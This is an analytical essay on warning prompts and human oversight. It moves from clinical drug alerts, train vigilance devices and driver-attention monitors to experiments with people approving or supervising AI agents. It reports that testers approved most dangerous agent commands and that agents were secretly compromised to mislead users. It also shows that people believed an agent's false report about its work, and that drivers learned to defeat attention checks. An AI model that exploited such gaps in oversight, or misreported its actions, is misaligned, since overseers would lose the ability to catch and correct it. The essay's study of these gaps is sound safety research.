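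A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad or that doctors are careless, and the rate alone doesn't show which. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji, Sarah Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient care. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with weak kidneys at nearly the same rate, 77% and 78%. But when the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

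*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to compare two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much to do or too many alerts to sort through. The other was desensitization, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it.

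Each additional reminder in a visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder, but the number of patients they saw made no difference. If that rate held throughout, a clinician who got five reminders in one visit would be about a quarter as likely to accept each one as a clinician who got only one. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient within a year. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, although desensitization would predict such a decline.

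This seems to conflict with the phone experiment, in which people heeded the same kind of warning less each week. The results may differ because a reminder about a new patient brings new information, even when the wording is familiar, and acting on it is useful. The students gained nothing visible by refusing an app. Ancker and colleagues also analysed existing records, and patients with many reminders may differ from others in ways that affect the decision.

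More recent work mostly supports the view that the volume and relevance of alerts matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research on drug safety, describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who got fewer than ten. These findings rest partly on the nurses' own accounts. The proposed remedies the review lists include ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to suppress those a prescriber usually ignores, but the evidence for them comes from single-site studies.

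Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that timing also matters. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation status, which was "not a priority" at that moment. The same person wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of the day wondering about them. Some staff felt no fatigue because their alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them.

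### Soft and hard stops

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin and can cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital's software finds both drugs on the patient's list, and the hospital can set it to respond in one of three ways.

1. A passive alert displays a message, and the doctor can carry on without answering it.
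2. A soft stop interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel it, or continue by clicking a button or giving a reason.
3. A hard stop blocks the order. The doctor has to change it, or leave the software and persuade somebody else, usually a pharmacist, to let it through.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested stronger alerts in two randomized trials in Philadelphia. The first, *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response* (2010), tested alerts about prescribing warfarin with common painkillers that also increase bleeding. Some clinicians got a "soft stop", an alert they had to answer, and the others got the usual passive alert. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the soft stops and 28% of the passive alerts, so requiring a response produced no benefit.

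The other trial tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin and the antibiotic together. It began in August 2006 and involved 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres. In the comparison group, pharmacists intervened as before when they saw the two drugs together. Penn Medicine reports that 342 of about 8,800 prescriptions for either drug triggered the rule. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, in 57.2% of cases with the stop and 13.5% without it.

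After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. Some patients need both drugs, and their doctors can manage the danger with a lower dose of warfarin and more frequent blood tests.

The block applied to 194 orders and stopped 111 of them. At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of the 194 anyway, so the block probably stopped about 85 more. The four known delays amount to about one for every 21 of those additional stopped orders. The block may still have been worthwhile if stopping the other 81 prevented enough serious bleeds, but the trial measured prescribing and was far too small to show whether it did. The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, including any that a patient needed.

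In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously". He gave as a good use the case of a doctor ordering isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Almost nothing would justify that order, but a doctor can have good reasons to prescribe warfarin with the antibiotic.

### What makes a prompt work

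Rarity helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a warning works. Strom's block appeared so seldom that most clinicians in the trial must never have seen it, and it changed far more decisions than the soft stop did. It was also much harder to get past, so we can't tell from the trial how much its rarity contributed. In the experiment with the false publisher, each person saw the plain box only once, and most still installed the software.

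A warning's accuracy seems to matter more, judging by how many people heeded browsers' malware warnings. Hospitals have a harder problem, because the same pair of drugs can be dangerous for one patient and sensible for another. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, used records of past patients on drugs like warfarin to study which alerts software could filter out. Filtering alerts this way is more promising than asking doctors to read every one with equal care.

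A prompt should also make clear what to do. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that the safe choice was a prominent button and the risky one was much less visible. The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The designers had also wanted people to understand the threat, but largely failed. That may be acceptable for a browser, because leaving the page is nearly always safe. If an agent similarly steered its user towards one button, the user would refuse more requests but would be no better at judging the next one.

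Two large trials by F. Perry Wilson and colleagues show how much a specific instruction can add to an alert. In *Electronic Health Record Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* (2021), the doctors of some of the 6,030 patients received an alert that the patient's kidneys were failing, with a link to standard orders. With the alert, 21.3% of patients got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% without it. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it, for reasons that remain unclear.

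The second trial, published in 2023, covered 5,060 patients. Its alerts named a drug the patient was taking that might be worsening the injury. Doctors stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. This difference was modest, and the trial did not establish that patients did better overall.

People are also more likely to heed a prompt if they can do so without giving up what they wanted. Someone who leaves a suspicious website usually loses little, but a doctor who cancels an antibiotic still has an infection to treat. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) studied alerts at a primary care clinic in Denver that appeared when a patient lacked a blood test that a drug required, or had an abnormal result. When the test was missing, the share of clinicians who ordered it rose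 from 39% before the alerts to 51% afterwards. When a result was abnormal, the share who abandoned the prescription rose from 5.6% to 10.9%.

The clinic had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to both increases. But far more clinicians were willing to add a blood test than to give up the drug. Backing up a database before deleting it has the same advantage, because it lets the developer carry on with the work.

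## Attention checks for drivers and train crews

Browsers and hospital software interrupt people when they detect a possible danger. Trains and many partly automated cars also interrupt when nothing is wrong, to check that the person in charge is still paying attention. These checks are the strictest friction in wide use. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle slows down or stops.

### Pedals and buttons on trains

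A dead-man's pedal is the simplest check. The driver has to keep it pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and the pedal rises. But anything heavy enough will hold it down. In 1986, a freight train hit a passenger train near Hinton, Canada, killing 23 people. Judge René Foisy's inquiry into the crash heard that crews often put a weight on the pedal, such as a worn-out brake shoe. At Waterfall, near Sydney, in 2003, a driver had a heart attack and his train derailed on a curve at nearly twice the speed limit, killing him and six passengers. The Waterfall inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down.

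A vigilance device requires the driver to take a new action at intervals. American locomotives that travel faster than 25 mph must have one, and federal rules set the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. The driver has to respond every 40 seconds at 60 mph and every 60 seconds at 40 mph, and in both cases the train covers two thirds of a mile between checks. Moving the throttle, braking or sounding the horn restarts the timer, so the alarm mostly interrupts drivers who have had nothing to do.

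This catches a driver who has collapsed, but a driver can also learn to press the button without thinking. For example, under Britain's Automatic Warning System, a horn sounds in the cab when a train approaches any signal that isn't green, and the driver must press a button within a few seconds or the brakes come on. The horn is the same for a caution signal as for a red one. On a busy line, a driver may cancel it repeatedly and be right to keep going.

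In October 1999, a driver leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express train. The crash killed 31 people. The driver had pressed a button to cancel the warning horn for that signal, as he had for the caution signals before it. Lord Cullen's inquiry attributed the mistake largely to poor training and a signal that was hard to see, so nobody can be sure that he pressed the button from habit. But pressing it clearly didn't mean he knew the signal was red. By the end of 2003, British railways had fitted thousands of signals with equipment that brakes a train heading past a red light, even if the driver has cancelled the horn.

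Public inquiries like these are a biased sample because they examine trains that crashed, and seldom trains that stopped safely after the driver fainted. They show how a check can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

### How cars check

Partial automation steers a car, keeps its speed and brakes for traffic, but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road and taking over. Carmakers check the driver's attention in two main ways. A torque sensor registers small turning forces on the steering wheel, which the software treats as a sign that the driver's hands are on it. A camera tracks where the driver's head and eyes point.

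Two detailed investigations describe what happens when a driver fails the check. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied Tesla's Autopilot in cars that checked attention by measuring torque on the steering wheel. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) examined Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera.

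| Stage | Autopilot, 2020 Tesla Model 3 | Hands-free BlueCruise, 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little turning force on the wheel | Five seconds of looking away from the road |
| Reminder | Message and flashing blue light | Message, usually with a chime |
| Alarm | Red icon and short tones | Continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel |
| Last resort | Continuous tone, slowing, and no automatic steering for the rest of the trip | Braking to about 6 mph or to a stop |

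*Adaptive automation*, a study of systems that respond to eye movements, points out that forcing a distracted driver to take over as a last resort seems unsafe, although the car industry has roughly taken that approach. It also describes the reverse, in which the person drives and the machine takes over if they look away.

### What drivers learned in a month

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, roughly one every three miles. In about half of the cases that could be checked on video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Some drivers used a knee instead of a hand to stop the reminders.

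Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to silence them. Over the same period, the share of time around first-stage reminders that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had at the start.

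The reminders even drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% while it was showing, because many turned to the central screen where the message appeared. They looked back at the road afterwards.

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the alerts long enough to lose access to Autopilot for the rest of a trip. There were 16 of these lockouts, and they fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues take the decline as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. That may be true, but the study can't confirm it, because it had no comparison group without them and 12 of the 16 lockouts involved one driver.

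*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 29 people who drove a Volvo for four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published the paper and ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. In two of the three groups, distraction increased during the second half of the month. The third group had the latest attention reminders but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. That group also did more motorway driving, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new reminders helped.

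### Brief glances at the road

Drivers should find it harder to trick a camera than a torque sensor, which can mistake a knee on the wheel for a hand. But that depends on what the software counts as looking at the road. In February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's camera had recorded where its driver looked during the last five seconds before the crash.

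| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. Any look of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer, so the software treated him as attentive and gave no alert. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2, spending 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without getting an alert.

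Eight days later, another Mach-E killed two people in Philadelphia. Its driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. The NTSB found that the camera system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, so she could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

The San Antonio driver may not have known how much depended on him. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake for no reason. The owner's manual warned that the system could not prevent crashes but did not mention this limit. A driver who had watched the car slow for traffic all evening had some reason to expect it to slow for the Honda.

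### Looking, understanding and being ready to act

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would do better if they were watching the road and knew the car's limits. Each of 106 Volvo Cars employees sat in a car that drove itself almost perfectly around a test track, following another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside, revealing either a stationary imitation car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

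The first 30 drivers had only brief instructions and no reminders, and the car braked for them. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car did not brake for the other 76, but it reminded them to watch the road. Some of them had also been taught in a class that the car would not detect objects on the road, and half of those got extra reminders to hold the wheel.

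| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour class | Watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Half-hour class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders worked as intended. Shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers who got them looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers who didn't. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Of the nine who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it in the last 15 seconds. The groups are too small to show whether the class or the extra reminders made any difference.

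Attention checks are supposed to make drivers look at the road, understand that the car will not deal with a hazard, and be ready to act in time. This experiment separates these three effects.

Looking still helped. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. But most of those who crashed watched throughout those seconds.

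Many of them failed to understand that they had to act. People who crashed rated their trust in the car at about 6 out of 7, and those who avoided the obstacle at about 4. One driver was about to steer round the bag but didn't, expecting the car to do it. People gave these ratings after the event, so some may have used trust to excuse a mistake. Still, half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed what they had been taught in the class. In the group with the manual, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, yet five of the 16 drivers still hit the bag 15 minutes later.

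Drivers can also realise too late that they need to act. Of the 60 who took the class, 52 realised at some point that they had to intervene, but only 44 avoided the obstacle, so at least eight realised it and still crashed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that a supervisor who has lost track of the situation needs time to catch up, and may not have it in an emergency. Automatic steering may also weaken the coordination between a driver's eyes and hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a study in which people looked further ahead when the car steered itself, but drove less steadily after taking over.

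The 28% is not an estimate for real roads, because the drivers knew they were in a test, with staff in the car and no other traffic, and some said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route manually, so it is unclear how many would have hit the object without automation. However, the experiment shows that a person can pass both usual checks, eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and still fail to prevent a crash.

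### Crash rates, ratings and rules

Attention checks might still be worthwhile if cars with partial automation crashed less overall. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that they do. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, but no automated steering, had 54% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom use it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably caused it. Better headlights may be one cause, since the difference was largest in the dark. Among BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

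The records didn't show whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. Nor can the comparison isolate the effect of the attention checks. Weak checks might cancel out a real benefit from the steering, or stronger checks might add nothing.

IIHS began rating these checks in March 2024. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that only one of the first 14 systems earned an "acceptable" rating and two earned "marginal". In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS criticised many systems for failing to check whether the driver was looking at the road or prepared to take control, and for reminders that were too late or too weak.

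In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks, and within months the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether the remedy was adequate. Two years after the recall, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. This relaxed the check on behaviour that gaze cameras are meant to prevent, while texting at the wheel remained illegal in nearly every American state.

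In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse in all new cars with partial automation. The United States still had no performance standard for such monitoring. The board also wanted Ford to make its system add up short distractions over time and recognise a phone held in the driver's line of sight. Those changes would close the gaps that the two crashes exposed, but the system would still measure only where the driver is looking. Ford told CNN, as KVIA reported, that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

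That September, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Europe had already approved Full Self-Driving, based on a safety file that Tesla had asked to keep sealed. The 43 videos suggest that the checks missed some sleeping drivers, even though sleep should be among the easiest states to detect. The videos can't show how common sleeping is among Tesla drivers.

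Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The first option now exists in some cities in the form of Waymo's driverless cars, where nobody has to prove that they are watching. In July 2026, IIHS reported that these cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers.

### Why approving a command is different

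A driver supervises a moving vehicle, so a hazard may appear at any moment. In Victor's experiment, people had about three seconds to notice the hazard, decide that the car would not respond, and steer. A coding agent that asks before it deletes a database has already stopped, and it can usually wait an hour while the developer reads the command. A periodic button press would test whether the developer stays alert between requests, which the task doesn't require. The button press would make more sense for someone watching an agent that acts without asking.

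The pause also allows a better check, because the agent can test what the user understands. It can ask a developer which database a command will delete, and a wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding. Carmakers can't quiz a driver about the stationary car ahead, so they monitor the driver's eyes and hands. OpenAI's Watch Mode, which checks that the user is still active, is closer to the carmakers' approach. A user could presumably learn to satisfy it by moving the mouse occasionally, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

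Stopping is also usually safer for an agent than for a car. A car that brakes in a motorway lane because its driver has fallen asleep may be hit from behind, whereas a halted agent normally only delays the work, unless it stops halfway through a change and leaves a system broken. Designers can therefore make agents stop much sooner than cars.

Drivers have a stronger reason to pay attention than most users of agents, because a mistake could kill them. Some still ate, read their phones and fell asleep, so there is little reason to expect developers, who face much less personal risk, to stay more alert.

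## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

When an agent asks for permission, its user can take as long as they like to answer. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people use that time. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

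Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also compared the two command by command, and its counts give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person who backs up an automatic reviewer is most useful if they catch what it misses. These testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed. Those 116 were probably less blatant, and so harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers' refusals to the reviewer's blocks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

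People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who approved fastest.

Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains little of the gap between people and software. If every tester had always done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Asking people less often might therefore help only slightly, unless the requests also improve. But professional testers may have had years of practice at clicking through prompts, and an hour with fewer prompts would not undo that habit.

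The 13.6% is probably lower than it would be in people's own projects. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and someone who approves a deletion in a throwaway environment may be judging the danger correctly. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the reviewer refused in this test. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but this reviewer is unlikely to have done that, since it seldom blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests.

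Anthropic used the experiment to justify making its automatic reviewer the default, but the experiment compared the reviewer only with ordinary prompts. No group of testers got fewer requests, an explanation of what the command would do, or a question to answer before deciding. The results are good evidence that ordinary prompts are a weak safeguard, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a better prompt would be more effective.

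### Prompts that include the evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is a November 2026 study of better prompts. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or refuse twelve requests from an agent, six of them harmful. In one case, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices, which the volunteer can't tell from the request alone.

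Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it put a sentence above the buttons saying what the action would do and highlighted the events that supported that sentence.

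| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which reduced harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first prompt and the third. Assembling the same information reduced them by another 8.3 points, or only ten requests out of 120. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their estimate of this second effect ranged from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Better organization may have helped people decide, but the study was too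 small to establish that. The evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision, is a little stronger.

People also refused more harmless requests as the prompts grew, so some of the gain came from greater caution. The sensitivity measure from the visual search experiments helps separate this caution from better judgment. People given the short description refused 45% of the harmful requests. If they had only become more cautious, refusing as many harmless requests as the last group did, they would have refused about 57% of the harmful ones. The last group refused 76%, so more than half of the improvement came from being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

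The assembled prompt didn't help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest prompts. Every statement they saw was correct, so the study doesn't show how many people would catch a wrong one.

In practice, software would have to find the evidence first. The researchers built a monitor to do this and tested it without volunteers. It recognized 107 of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions automatically, the harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Software that can assemble the evidence for a person can therefore often make the decision itself. The researchers suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence and telling them what is missing.

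A similar idea worked less well in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In the final experiment, twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed answers that a web agent had produced, half of which were wrong. Every answer came with the usual long record of steps and screenshots, and some also came with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant parts of the record.

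Their accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. They also found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but there is no sign that the new display helped them catch more errors.

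These two studies may differ because their evidence came from different sources. In the approval study, the statements came from an independent record of what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their annotations on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the requirement got a green tick. One participant said of the ticks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". A prompt that repeats the agent's account in a tidier form could make people more confident in a mistake.

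People also believed the agent's account in live work. In the first of the team's three studies, twelve people each ran three web tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve certain actions. The results were wrong in 16 of 31 attempts. In one of these, the agent reported adding three items to a food order, and the person believed it, though the basket held only two.

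### Alerts that raised trust

An alert can also interrupt people without telling them much. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people recruited online three tasks each, from a set of nine that included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and answering email. In every task, the researchers had secretly compromised the agent so that it misled the user or acted against them. Some people saw only a notice at the start, some saw a reminder with every reply, and others got an alert that stopped them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

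People noticed a problem 8.6% of the time with the opening notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. Li and colleagues describe the first figure as a share of participants, but the counts (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180) fit shares of tasks. Of the 303 participants, 85 noticed a problem in at least one task. The difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

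Both probably worked better than the opening notice, which only 24% of people remembered seeing, but it is unclear by how much. The paper describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100, but its results come from groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the groups were formed in some other way, differences between their members could explain part of the result. A person could also answer "yes" just because an alert had appeared. Every task contained a problem, so the study could not measure how often an alert would make people suspicious of good work.

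The alert's effect varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the time and effort a person needs to find out whether something is safe. A user may spot a badly written letter at a glance, but has to look up and compare prices to check a travel recommendation. The alert made people stop in both cases, but it did not make the recommendation any easier to check. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it after seeing the results and did not measure how long each check took. Each figure for the alert also comes from only about 20 people.

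Knowing that a task was dangerous didn't help much either. People rated the medical report as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed the problem only 7.3% of the time. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other users with the opening notice, at 6.8% compared with 9.6%. Li and colleagues emphasize this "Expert's Paradox", but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

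More worryingly, among people who missed the problem, those who had seen reminders or alerts often reported a larger rise in trust than those who had seen only the opening notice. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A user who is warned but neither finds the danger nor learns that they missed it may therefore check less next time.

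Some of this rise may come from who was left in the comparison. People who noticed problems tended to be less trusting to begin with, so if an alert helped more sceptics notice, those who still missed the problem would be a more trusting group even if nobody's attitude had changed. The study also ended after about 40 minutes, too soon to see whether people would act as if they trusted the agent more.

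Li and colleagues argue that designers should add "calibrated friction", partly because people who got the alert rated the experience highly. But those high ratings came mostly from people who missed the problem. They rated the experience 4.59 for pleasantness on average, while people who got the alert and noticed the problem rated it 3.96. A company that chose its warnings by user satisfaction could end up with the ones that reassure people most.

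### Watching an agent browse the web

Other experiments had people watch an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied websites with "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on eight others. When supervising, they watched recordings they could pause, and they skipped the task if they disagreed with the agent.

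Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that four of those were ties. People did better as supervisors in ten tasks and worse in two. Averaged over the tasks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. Only about eleven people did each task each way, so the differences for most individual tasks are uncertain.

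Much of the improvement may have come from Operator. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor, it avoided the trick in eleven tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks produced nearly all of the supervisors' failures. Supervisors avoided the trick in them only 54% of the time on average, though this was better than the 33% for people working alone. Operator had stopped roughly where it needed a person's judgement, but the person often accepted the bad terms anyway.

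People also noticed less while supervising. They said they had seen nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and thirteen had to guess why it had chosen something. Tang and colleagues found that people nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but the study lasted only an hour and they had not seen the same prompt hundreds of times.

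Skipping a task counted as avoiding the trick, and people often skipped when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Such caution protects people from dangers they haven't identified. But they lost little by abandoning a made-up shopping task, and would presumably be less willing to abandon a real one.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of sharing work between a person and an agent, in a study of 48 people on live websites. The four ways differed in how much the person delegated and how closely the person stayed involved. The agent took fewer problematic actions when it and the person agreed on a plan first, but planning did not help people as much in correcting such actions once they were visible.

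That result shows a difference between preventing errors and catching them. A person who reads a plan can rule out a bad approach before the agent starts, but may be no better at spotting trouble an hour later. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended only partly on the controls they had. It also depended on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. The comparison, with four strategies and 48 people, is too small to rank the strategies with much confidence, and participants rated none of them best on every measure.

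### Checks that could not find the fault

People may check an agent's work and still miss a fault because they check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, which the tests did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

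People fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got with each fault.

| Step reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
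| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less targeted checks. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate how much a member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people had evidence on their screen of a fault but did not realize what it meant.

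In 65 of the 71 cases, people had already done some extra checking, and most of them still missed the fault or failed to fix it. This is a problem for any design that demands proof of effort, such as an agent that requires its user to run a test before approving a change. It would be more useful for the agent to tell the user what the existing tests leave out, for example, refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

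People who fixed a silent fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes came after the person had found the fault, because fixing it takes time, so these results don't show that a forced delay would help.

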